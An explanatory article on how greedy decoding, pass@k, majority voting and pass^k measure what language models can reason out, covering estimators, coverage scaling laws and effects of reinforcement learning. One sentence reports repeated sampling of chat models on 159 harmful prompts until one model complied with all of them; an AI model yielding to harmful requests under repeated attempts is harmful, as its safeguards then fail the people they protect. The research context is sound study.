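# Greedy Decoding, Repeated Sampling and Pass@k as Evidence of What Language Models Can Reason Out

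## What is measured when a model is sampled

A language model is a program that takes any stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece is. It produces a response by adding one piece after another, and the person running it decides how each piece is chosen. Always taking the most probable piece gives a single fixed response to each question, while drawing at random according to the probabilities gives a new response on nearly every run. The two procedures can therefore give different answers to the same question. On a hard mathematics problem, a model may give a wrong answer when it always takes the most probable piece, but the right answer in 5 of 100 random runs.

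When a model solves a problem in only 5% of its attempts, researchers' standard scores give different results. Under one score the model has solved the problem, under another it has failed, and a third records only the 5% success rate. The choice of score can therefore affect conclusions such as whether a round of training gave a model a new ability or only made it more reliable at what it could already do.

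### How a model produces a response

Each piece of text is a token, which can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, divide each step between the model and a decoder. The model takes in the question and any response so far, and computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The decoder then turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 9.5 × 10^93 possible continuations of 20 tokens. That is too many to list, so drawing samples is the practical way to learn which answers a model gives and how often.

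A number T, the temperature, controls how scores become probabilities. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the usual formula:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the raw score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the operation is written softmax(z/T). For a vocabulary of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities at T = 1 are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. At T = 0.5 the first token rises to 86.7% and the last falls to 1.6%, while at T = 2 they are 50.6% and 18.6%. *HPC-Coder* (2023) describes both limits: as T approaches 0, the highest-scoring token takes all the probability, and as T grows without limit, every token becomes equally likely. Greedy decoding corresponds to the lower limit, with the decoder taking the most probable token at every step. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so software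 treats a temperature setting of 0 as an instruction to decode greedily.

Many experimenters also cut off the least likely tokens. In top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, the decoder keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold (usually about 0.95), rescales those probabilities to sum to 1, and draws from that set. In the example above at T = 1, the first two tokens hold 91% of the probability, so a threshold of 0.9 removes the third and raises the other two to 73.1% and 26.9%. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, but top-p sampling does, so no number of samples can produce an answer that depends on a discarded token.

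Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable response. Suppose the first token is X with probability 60% and Y with probability 40%, and that X leads to three equally likely endings while Y leads to only one. Greedy decoding picks X and produces a response with a total probability of 20%, although the response that begins with Y has a probability of 40%. Holtzman and colleagues note that finding the most probable full response is intractable for models of this kind. Many differently worded responses can also end in the same final answer, and a greedy run produces one response regardless of how many others lead to a different answer.

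Current models usually write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the final answer, so the paths are long. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) reviews why this helps. A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in the single pass of computation that a direct answer allows, and each intermediate token gives it another pass. A sample is one complete response drawn at random, including both the reasoning and the answer. In mathematics, an automatic grader typically marks only the answer.

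### Competence, performance and "latent" ability

The standard terms for the difference between what a system can do and what it does on a given occasion come from linguistics. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky separated competence, "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language", from performance, "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so performance would directly reflect competence only in an idealised speaker with unlimited memory and unbroken attention. Millière and Rathkopf restate the distinction for language models without relying on the idea of knowledge. They define performance as how closely behaviour fits a standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Inferring one from the other can go wrong in both directions,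 since a student can pass without competence by cheating or fail despite having it by panicking.

Calling an ability latent means that it exists but present conditions keep it from showing, which implies that some change of conditions would bring it out. Prompting a model to reason in writing before it answers is one such change, and Millière and Rathkopf count the resulting improvement as evidence of a capability that the direct prompt had left unexpressed. Repeated sampling only adds attempts and leaves the model, the question and the settings the same, so it is unclear whether it improves the conditions at all.

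Some would drop the distinction between competence and performance for machines. The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so that a failure is a failure of competence. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) cites his argument but proposes that, if the distinction applies, competence corresponds to the probabilities a model assigns to strings of text, and performance to what it produces when prompted. On that reading, a 5% probability of a right answer is a fact about the model's competence, but the paper's proposal doesn't settle how much competence 5% amounts to.

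### The measures

The success probability p is the chance that one sample solves a given problem under stated decoding settings. Changing the temperature or cut-off changes p, so p means little without those settings. The average of p over a set of problems is pass@1.

The chance that at least one of k samples is correct is pass@k, which many papers call coverage. One sample fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. For a single problem, then,

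pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score for a benchmark is the average of this quantity over its problems. The measure came into wide use through Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who tested OpenAI's Codex models on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems. Each problem comes with unit tests, small checks that run the program and compare its output with the expected one.

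Pass@k should be calculated for each problem and then averaged across problems. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval problems on which their largest Codex model has success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 samples, the model is almost certain to solve the first two and has a 39% chance of solving the third, so pass@100 over the three is about 80%. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.36, and putting that into the formula gives a pass@100 of practically 100%. A high pass@1 on a benchmark can come from a few problems that the model always solves, and its success on those doesn't show how well it will do on the rest.

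A correct answer among k samples is of little use to someone who cannot tell which one it is. Best-of-k measures accuracy when a scorer or checker picks one of the k samples. With a perfect checker, best-of-k equals pass@k, which Chen and colleagues describe as the result of letting an oracle with knowledge of the unit tests choose. A weaker checker gives lower accuracy. Their model Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, choosing the sample with the highest average token log-probability under the model solved 44.5%, and choosing by the unit tests solved 77.5%.

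When responses end in a short answer, a vote can select one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this procedure, maj@k, under the name self-consistency. It draws k samples, ignores the reasoning and takes the most frequent final answer. It is usually called majority voting, although a plurality is enough, and it does not require knowing the right answer. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) argues that the vote estimates the model's own distribution of answers. In its experiments, the share of cases in which the vote matched the model's most probable answer approached 100% as the number of samples grew. More samples therefore help exactly when the most probable answer is the right one.

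Pass^k, the strictest of the measures, is the chance that all k samples are correct, which for a single problem is p^k. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents that talk to a simulated user and look things up in a database, introduced it because such work requires consistency, while pass@k rewards finding a solution that someone can then check. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, reports both measures for three attempts per task. On one group of 48 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 54.2% and all three times on 31.2%. For GPT-6 Astra, on another group, the two figures are equal, which can happen only if the model succeeded on each task either every time or never.

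These measures can be computed from the same set of responses. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) studied how well small models decide which entry in a knowledge base a name refers to. It drew 10 responses per name and used the same 10 for majority voting and pass@k. Because the responses are the same, any difference between two such scores comes from the scoring method.

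### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of samples

Nobody observes p directly. An experimenter has n samples of one problem, c of them correct, and wants pass@k for some k no larger than n. It is possible to draw exactly k samples and see whether any is correct, as Kulal and colleagues did in 2019, but the result is noisy. The obvious shortcut is to estimate p by c/n and put it into the formula, which gives 1 − (1 − c/n)^k. Chen and colleagues showed that this comes out too low on average and proposed another estimator:

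pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all groups of k samples that contain no correct sample.

If 2 of 10 samples are correct and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups of five samples, and 56 of them contain only failures. The pass@5 estimate is therefore 1 − 56/252 = 0.778. The shortcut, which uses the observed failure rate of 0.8, gives 1 − 0.8^5 = 0.672.

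The shortcut is too low on average, even though its value here, 0.672, is exactly right if p is 0.2. An experimenter who draws 10 samples from a model with p = 0.2 will find exactly 2 correct only about 30% of the time. Averaged over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, the estimator of Chen and colleagues gives 0.672 and the shortcut gives 0.594. Chen and colleagues explain that the shortcut amounts to drawing k samples from the pool of n with replacement, so the same failure can turn up twice in one group. They found that the gap narrows as n grows but does not fully close even when n is more than five times k. A laboratory that used the shortcut and merely drew more samples would therefore appear to have a better model.

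The estimator is unbiased because the fraction C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) is an average over all groups of k samples, counting 1 for a group that failed entirely and 0 for any other. Any particular group fails entirely with probability (1 − p)^k, so each count has that expected value, and so does their average. Chen and colleagues derive the result differently, by summing over the possible values of c. They used 200 samples per problem and values of k up to 100, where C(n, k) runs to 59 digits, so their program multiplies out the ratio term by term instead of computing the two large numbers. In the small example that product is 4/9 × 5/10, or 0.222.

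The matching estimator for pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k samples in which every sample is correct. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) presents it alongside the pass@k estimator. Both estimators assume that one attempt doesn't affect the next. This is automatic for math questions, but when an agent edits files or changes a database, the experimenter has to restore the starting state before each new attempt.

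### Two problems on which the measures disagree

A hypothetical model faces two problems. On problem A, it gives the right answer in 5% of samples and one wrong answer in 40%, and the other 55% are spread over many other wrong answers. On problem B, it gives the right answer in 30% of samples, and no single wrong answer exceeds 5%, so its errors are spread over at least 14 different answers. Greedy decoding fails on both. It can fail on B even though the right answer is by far the most frequent, because it picks the most probable token at each step and can easily end in an answer that few samples share.

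| Measure | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | wrong | wrong | 0% |
| pass@1 | 5% | 30% | 17.5% |
| pass@16 | 56% | 99.7% | 77.8% |
| pass^4 | 0.0006% | 0.81% | 0.41% |
| maj@k, very large k | wrong | right | 50% |

The same model with the same settings can thus receive almost any grade between 0% and 78%. The measures also differ in how far apart they place the two problems. B is six times as easy for this model as A by success probability, but the ratio falls below two under pass@16 and rises to 1,296 under pass^4. In a vote on A, the 40% answer becomes more likely to beat the right one as the number of samples grows. Someone who relied on the vote over a million samples, with no way to check them, would therefore be confidently wrong, even though about 50,000 of the samples would be correct.

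### What training does to these numbers

The dispute is most active where researchers compare a model before and after training. A base model is the starting point for further training, and has usually learned only to predict text. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses such models for its mathematics experiments, but its programming experiments start from models already trained to follow instructions.

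Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own samples. An automatic check gives each response a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and the training algorithm makes rewarded responses more probable. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as the most widely adopted RLVR algorithm. GRPO compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same question, so the model learns nothing from a question if all the responses are correct or all are incorrect.

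Suppose that RLVR raises a model's success probability on problem A from 5% to 80%. This is a large improvement in pass@1, but pass@256 barely changes, because the model before RLVR already had a better than 99.99% chance of at least one correct answer in 256 samples.

Which of these descriptions is right depends on what counts as an ability, and each measure fits a different view. People who hold that one correct sample shows the ability use pass@k with a large k. Yue and colleagues do so, and they don't use best-of-k or majority voting because either can miss a correct solution that the model produced. By this standard, the imaginary model can solve both problems. If a model's ability is judged by the answer it gives most often, the measure is maj@k, and the model can solve B but not A. People who require an ability to be reliable use pass^k or Cover@τ, the share of problems whose success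 probability is at least a threshold τ. At any high threshold, they would say the model can solve neither problem. The remaining view replaces the yes-or-no question with a success rate, 5% on A and 30% on B. Pass@1 averages these rates over problems, and experimenters can measure them only with error.

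## The view that one correct solution shows the ability

Suppose a model writes 1,000 attempted proofs of a theorem, and a proof checker (a program that verifies every step) accepts one of them. That proof is valid no matter how many other attempts failed. People who count a single success as enough also conclude that the model can prove the theorem. They give failed attempts much less weight, since the next one might succeed, and so they think an average over all attempts understates what the model can do.

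Yue and colleagues argue along these lines against both greedy decoding and average accuracy. A model can fail a difficult problem in a few attempts but solve it with more, so they treat a problem as within a model's potential if any of k samples is correct. They measure the model's "reasoning boundary" by the share of such problems. They say they are not assessing practical usefulness, for which majority voting and best-of-k are better suited. They ask whether RLVR lets a model solve problems that its base model could not solve at all. Majority voting could be misleading here, because training can turn a rare right answer into the most frequent one.

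The argument depends on correct solutions being hard to reach without the ability. Yue and colleagues consider pass@k accurate for programming, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. They are more cautious about mathematics, where a faulty chain of thought can still end in the right answer.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard original mathematics problems. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so guessing scores about zero. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) counts the problems that any model has solved on any run, even once. Epoch AI argues that if today's models can generate the right ideas for a problem at all, future models are more likely to solve it reliably.

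A later result offers a small test of that prediction. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a single run of GPT-5.2 Pro on 48 problems from the benchmark's hardest tier. Earlier models had solved 13 of them at least once. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 (85%) but only 4 of the other 35 (11%). One earlier success was therefore a good guide to what a newer model would solve. But the earlier successes came from many models, so the result may only reflect that some problems are easier for every model. It is weak evidence that one correct solution shows a particular model's ability. Epoch AI still reports whether problems have been solved at least once. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives a pass@10 of 38% for GPT-5.4 on the same tier and puts the share of problems that any model had ever solved at 42%.

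### How coverage grows with the number of samples

In 2024, most users and developers still gave a model one attempt per problem. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured what happens with thousands. They used five tasks:

- GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and MATH, a harder set, with 128 problems from each.
- MiniF2F-MATH, with 130 problems to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check.
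- CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems.
- SWE-bench Lite, in which a model has to fix real reported faults in software projects.

The experiments on math and programming-contest tasks used 10,000 independent samples per problem from two Llama-3 models. Those on MATH and CodeContests also included smaller Gemma and Pythia models. The SWE-bench Lite experiments used only 250 samples per problem because each sample is a whole session of reading and editing files.

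| Model and task | Coverage with one sample | Coverage with many samples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |
| Gemma-2B on CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M on MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| All eight Pythia models on CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000) |

A weaker model with 250 attempts beat the best single-attempt result on SWE-bench Lite at the time, 43%, by 13 points. With only five attempts per issue, DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the issues at a total cost of $10.80. In the same software framework, with one attempt per issue, GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

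The coverage figures for GSM8K and MATH depend on using the answer key to pick out the correct sample, and majority voting recovered almost none of the later gains. Automatic checks can also be wrong. On 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite issues, the tests gave inconsistent results for the same code. This especially affects pass@k, because one lucky pass in 250 attempts is enough to count an issue as solved. However, Brown and colleagues found similar results after removing the affected issues. Errors can also hide correct answers. Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed all 10,000 attempts on only one of the GSM8K problems, and the answer key for that problem was wrong.

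These models are long out of date, and the lasting interest of the experiment is in the shape of the curves. On most tasks, a simple formula described how coverage c depends on the number of samples k:

c ≈ exp(a·k^b)

Here a and b are constants that Brown and colleagues fitted separately for each model and task. They call the formula an exponentiated power law because the logarithm of coverage is proportional to a power of k. The two SWE-bench Lite figures in the table give a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. A curve through those two points predicts 27% coverage with five samples, fairly close to the measured 29.6%, and 65% with 1,000 samples. Some curves fitted the data poorly, most noticeably on MiniF2F-MATH. With a negative b, the formula approaches 100% as k grows, so it cannot account for problems that the model will never solve.

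### Why the curves rise so slowly

On any single problem, extra samples help much faster than this, because the chance that all k samples fail, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially. With p = 0.5, it is 0.2% after 9 samples and about 10^−30 after 99. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) asked in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* why scores on a benchmark of such problems improve so slowly.

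Their answer is that success probabilities vary from problem to problem. If every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally common on a benchmark, the average failure rate after k samples is 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after 9 samples and still 1% after 99. After k samples, the model has almost certainly solved every problem on which p is well above 1/k. The remaining failures come mostly from problems with p below about 1/k, and the share of those problems shrinks only in proportion to 1/k.

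Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose that near p = 0 the density of problems is C·p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. For large k, the average failure rate is then

∫ (1 − p)^k · C·p^(b−1) dp ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, so Γ(b) is just a number once b is fixed. The approximation comes from replacing (1 − p)^k with e^(−kp), which is accurate for the small values of p that matter here. When coverage is close to 100%, the failure rate nearly equals minus the logarithm of coverage, so this is the law that Brown and colleagues fitted, with the minus sign in the exponent written out. The converse holds as well: under mild conditions, only a distribution of this form near zero can produce a power law in k.

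They checked the explanation on Brown and colleagues' Pythia samples for MATH, and on data from repeated attempts to get chat models to comply with 159 harmful prompts. In both cases the failure rate on each item fell exponentially while the average followed a power law. The one exception, Llama 3 8B Instruct, also fitted the theory. It eventually complied with every prompt within the sampling budget, so it had no tail of very small probabilities, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law.

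Schaeffer and colleagues argue that fixed probabilities and independent draws are enough to produce a steady rise in coverage over four orders of magnitude, so the rise need not mean that the model keeps finding new abilities the longer it tries. The curve also has no bend to mark where the model's ability might end. They prefer the term "average success rate" to "coverage" because "coverage" suggests that each problem either is or is not solved after k attempts.

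### Unlimited samples and realistic ones

The view gives absurd results if k has no limit. Brown and colleagues point out that with unlimited samples, any model that gives every sequence a non-zero probability will reach perfect coverage. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) calls this the degeneracy of pass@k at large k. An untrained network that picks tokens at random would count as able to prove every theorem whose proof is short enough for it to output, and no model would count as more able than another.

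Top-p sampling discards unlikely tokens, so some problems could stay unsolved at the threshold of 0.95 that Yue and colleagues used, no matter how many samples the model generates. This is a poor way to define the limit of a model's ability, because the limit depends on the decoder's settings. Removing the threshold would make all of these problems solvable in principle without any change to the model.

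Yue and colleagues accept that random tokens would eventually form a correct solution, but only after an astronomically large number of attempts, whereas they find that base models succeed at k = 128 or 1,024. Tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 have a chance of about 1 in 10^94 of matching one particular 20-token text, while a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 samples probably has a success rate near 1 in 1,000. This difference shows that the model is doing something very different from typing at random, but it doesn't show that the line between able and unable belongs at 1,024 samples.

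Other researchers put k elsewhere. Le and colleagues recommend values between 2 and 32, on the grounds that a larger k gives flawed reasoning more chances to stumble on a correct solution and makes it harder to tell models apart. The choice matters a great deal, as the success probability needed for an even chance of counting as "solved" shows:

| k | Where it comes from | Success probability needed |
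|---|---|---|
| 32 | Top of the range that Le and colleagues recommend | 2.1% |
| 128 | Lower value in Yue and colleagues' reply | 0.54% |
| 1,024 | Higher value in Yue and colleagues' reply | 0.068% |
| 10,000 | Brown and colleagues' largest budget | 0.007% |

None of these values is based on a property of the model. "Realistic" refers to what researchers can afford. At the prices in Brown and colleagues' comparison, 250 attempts at one SWE-bench Lite issue cost $1.80. If the price halved, the same money would buy 500 attempts, and the model's boundary would expand even though the model hadn't changed.

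A cutoff for k would be less arbitrary if pass@k levelled off as k grew, because the exact value of k would then hardly matter. Epoch AI found signs of this in October 2025. On Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath, GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run, 43% in at least one of 8 runs and 46% in at least one of 32. Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before, and Epoch AI estimated that the total would level off below 50%. It then ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each of ten randomly chosen unsolved problems, and GPT-5 solved none of them. Changing the conditions added more solved problems than repeating the runs did. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system in the comparison had solved, while the 32 GPT-5 runs contributed one.

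The evidence for the plateau is weaker than it looks. A model that fails 100 times in a row could still have a 3% chance of success on each attempt, at the usual 95% confidence level. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The chance of getting all ten right is 1 in 1,024, and the model would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem. Epoch AI would still consider that problem within reach, but 132 attempts, the total for each of the ten problems, would all fail about 88% of the time. Some unsolved problems may also have been faulty. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems.

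### What training can build on

Several papers from 2026 tie pass@k to training, which could separate the problems a model can solve from those it can't less arbitrarily than a sampling budget does. RLVR can strengthen a solution only if the model produces it at least once during training, so a rare success matters because training could make it common. *The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this connection most directly. It takes a high pass@k to mean that RLVR can teach the model to solve the problem, and consistent failure over a vast number of samples to suggest that the problem lies beyond the model's boundary. *AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also adopts pass@k as the "reasoning capability boundary", and sorts problems by the base model's success probability. It treats problems with a probability near 0 as beyond the model's capabilities, those near 1 as already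 mastered, and those in between as the ones where RLVR is useful.

Ni and colleagues used pass@k to choose a training method for diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and can fill in its tokens in any order. With one sample per problem, free order often did as well as left-to-right order or better. With 1,024 samples, the model LLaDA-Instruct solved 21.3% of HumanEval problems only in left-to-right order and 0.6% only in free order. They therefore trained the model in left-to-right order, and it reached 89.1% on GSM8K, which compares well with methods that kept the free order. This result fits the learnability argument, but left-to-right training also replaced an approximate calculation with an exact one, which may have contributed to the score.

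Training draws far fewer than 1,024 samples per problem for any one update. If p is the chance that a single response is correct, the chance that all G responses in a GRPO group fail, and so provide no training signal, is (1 − p)^G (Zhou, 2026, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*). With groups of 8, this is 43.0% for a problem with p = 10%, 92.3% for p = 1% and 98.4% for p = 0.2%. A problem with p = 0.2% has an 87% chance of counting as solved at k = 1,024, but a training run that returned to it ten times would have about a 15% chance of producing any correct response, assuming that p stayed the same. A pass@1024 score can therefore include many problems from which an ordinary training run is unlikely to learn anything.

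In theory, training has the same difficulty with unlimited samples. Zhou considers an ideal form of reinforcement learning that accounts for every possible response. It would multiply the odds of a correct response by a fixed factor, so it would strengthen any solution with a probability above zero. With a factor of 500, a success probability of 0.2% would become 50%. Real training can use only the samples it draws. The learnability argument therefore replaces an arbitrary k with the number of samples drawn for each problem in training. That number depends on the group size and the number of passes through the problems, so two training runs that start from the same model can have different boundaries. Zhou classes a problem as out of reach if the base model's pass@256 is 40% or less, which corresponds to a success probability of about 0.2% or less per sample, and describes such thresholds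 as "not fundamental constants".

If pass@k indicates what training can build on, it seems natural to train a model to maximise it, and several groups have tried. Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues that it is useful for diagnosis but a poor objective. Training follows a gradient, the direction in which small changes to the model's parameters raise the score fastest. For a single problem, differentiating the formula for pass@k gives

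∇pass@k = k·(1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p

The gradient of pass@k points in the same direction as ∇p, the gradient of the plain success probability, and differs only in size. With k = 8, the multiplier on ∇p is 5.6 at p = 5%, 0.06 at 50% and practically zero at 90%. Training on pass@8 would therefore do little to make a solution that works half the time reliable. The multiplier is largest when p is close to zero, but the training algorithm estimates the gradient from samples, and if none of them is correct, the estimate is zero whatever the multiplier.

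Yu still considers a low pass@1 with a high pass@k informative, because it indicates that the model's distribution contains low-probability correct solutions. Yu would use pass@k only for evaluation and train with methods that explicitly search for varied solutions.

Parts of this case against pass@k as an objective are weaker than they appear. Training on pass@1 also gets no signal when every sample fails, so the missing signal is no reason to prefer pass@1. The two gradients point in the same direction on any single problem, but training adds up gradients over many problems, and the sums can differ in direction. With k = 8, the multiplier gives a problem at p = 5% about 90 times the weight of one at 50%, which can change the combined direction considerably. Training on pass@k can therefore shift effort toward problems the model rarely solves, but it still depends on the model producing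 a first correct sample.

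## The view that the most frequent answer is what the model can do

Someone who asks a model a mathematics question usually wants one answer and has no answer key. On problem A, where 5% of samples are right and 40% share one wrong answer, a set of 16 samples has a 56% chance of including a right answer, but it also includes the shared wrong answer about six times on average. Nothing in the samples shows which answer is right. The person computing pass@16 can give credit for the right one only because they already know the solution.

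People who judge ability by the most frequent answer do not allow that outside help. They hold that a model can solve a problem if, over many runs, it reaches the right answer more often than any other. They measure this with maj@k, using a large k.

### Counting answers

In the original self-consistency experiments, Google researchers gave a model a few worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning. They drew 40 samples per question and counted whatever followed the words "The answer is" as each sample's vote.

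Because the vote ignores the reasoning, it adds up the probability of every route to an answer. If r stands for a chain of thought and a for a final answer, then

P(a) = Σᵣ P(r, a)

where the sum runs over all the chains of thought that the model could write. Suppose that one chain ending in 26 has a probability of 3%, and ten differently worded chains ending in 18 have a probability of 2% each. The most probable single response ends in 26, but the model answers 18 at least 20% of the time. Nobody could list all the chains and add them up. The share of samples that end in 18 estimates the sum without a list.

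Supporters say that the vote total across many samples shows what the model concludes, while a single run also depends on chance differences in wording. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* compares voting to the way a person becomes more confident in a result after reaching it by several methods. The paper's hypothesis is that correct lines of reasoning tend to agree on the answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones. The comparison is imperfect because all the samples come from one model and can contain the same error.

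The gains over greedy decoding were large for the time. PaLM-540B, then Google's largest language model, went from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K and from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions. The much smaller UL2-20B only went from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. UL2-20B scored zero on a task of joining the last letters of four words, both with and without the vote.

Finding the most frequent answer requires software that can tell when two answers are the same. A thousand attempted proofs of a theorem, or a thousand programs for the same task, will nearly all be written differently, so there are almost no repeated answers to count. The view is therefore of little use for proofs and code, where the case for pass@k is strongest.

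### When the vote is right

Suppose a sample gives the right answer with probability c and the most common wrong answer with probability w. As the number of samples k grows, the share of samples with each answer approaches that answer's probability. With enough samples, the vote is therefore right if c is greater than w, even if c is less than half, and wrong if c is smaller than w.

The number of samples needed depends on how far apart c and w are. If c is greater than w, the chance that this wrong answer ties with or beats the right one is at most

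(1 − (√c − √w)²)^k

This is a standard Chernoff bound. Let C and W be the numbers of samples with the right answer and with the wrong one. For any s ≥ 1, s^(W − C) is at least 1 whenever W ≥ C, so its average is at least the chance of a tie or a loss. Each sample multiplies that average by 1 − c − w + ws + c/s. Choosing s = √(c/w) minimizes this factor and gives the formula.

On problem B, the right answer has a probability of 30%. If the errors are split evenly among 14 wrong answers, at 5% each, the chance that any of them ties with or beats the right answer in a vote of 100 samples is at most about 0.02%. On problem A, the right answer is less likely than a wrong one, so the same bound limits its chance of winning a vote. A single sample is right 5% of the time, and a vote of 40 samples is right less than 0.1% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the 40 is right (pass@40) is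 87%.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, extend the condition to a whole benchmark. They prove that as k grows, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is right, which they call the modal ceiling. Because of this limit, maj@k, unlike pass@k, needs no cutoff for k to avoid absurd results. A program that typed random tokens would get no credit under maj@k, because the right answer would be no more frequent than countless wrong ones. The limit still depends on decoding settings, since changing the temperature can change which answer is most common.

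Awkwardly, the condition also makes the verdict depend on how the errors are distributed, as well as on how often the model succeeds. If the model gets problem C right in 45% of samples and gives the same wrong answer in the other 55%, then judged by its most frequent answer it can solve B but not C, even though it gets C right more often. Offering the same question as multiple choice could reverse the verdict, because it forces the errors onto a few options.

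Bay and Yearick analysed 256 samples from the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH. The most common answer was right on 45% of the problems, but more than half of the samples were right on only 20%. On the other 25%, the right answer was the most common because the wrong samples were split among different answers.

### The gap between finding and choosing

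The main argument for the vote over pass@k is that a correct sample is of little use to someone who can't identify it. Brown and colleagues tested three common methods of choosing an answer from their GSM8K and MATH samples. One was the plain vote. The other two used a reward model, a separate model trained to score responses, either to choose the highest-scoring sample or to weight each sample's vote by its score.

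On MATH, Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.4% at 10,000. Over the same range, the best result from the three methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. All three levelled off at around 100 samples, although the paper's abstract puts the plateau at several hundred. The condition predicts this plateau for the vote, since a right answer that turns up a few times in 10,000 samples doesn't change which answer is most common.

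Bay and Yearick measured the same gap on other data. They reanalysed two sets of samples that other researchers had released, including Brown and colleagues' samples for GSM8K, and ran no models themselves.

| Model and benchmark | Samples per problem | At least one sample right | Chosen answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH (Brown and colleagues) | 10,000 | 98.4% | 41.4% (best of three methods) |
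| Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K (Bay and Yearick) | 10,000 | 100% | 87% (vote) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on MATH-500 (Bay and Yearick) | 256 | 88% | 45% (vote) |

In the last row, a single sample was right about 27% of the time, so voting added 18 points but missed another 43. Voting had nearly stopped improving by 64 samples.

Bay and Yearick also warn that extra samples can make the chosen answer worse. They prove this for individual problems such as A, where the right answer is possible but not the most common. Their benchmark averages level off rather than fall, so they overstate their result for whole benchmarks in the title. They suggest that more varied sampling could raise the ceiling, but they leave testing this to later work.

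*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) measures a method by its regret, which on a problem with a single right answer is the chance of returning a wrong one. It proves that for some problems the regret of the vote stays above a fixed value no matter how many samples it uses. For a plain vote that returns one answer, such a problem exists whenever the right answer has a probability of a third or less, because a single wrong answer can have all the remaining probability. The theorem doesn't show how common these problems are. In the MATH-500 samples, the vote missed about half of the problems for which the right answer appeared at least once.

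Choosing the sample with the highest reward-model score has a different weakness, because drawing more samples raises the chance of including a wrong answer that scores too highly. Di and colleagues prove that in the worst case the regret grows with the number of samples. Their method combines the two approaches by discarding every answer whose share of the samples falls below a threshold, then taking the highest-scoring answer that remains.

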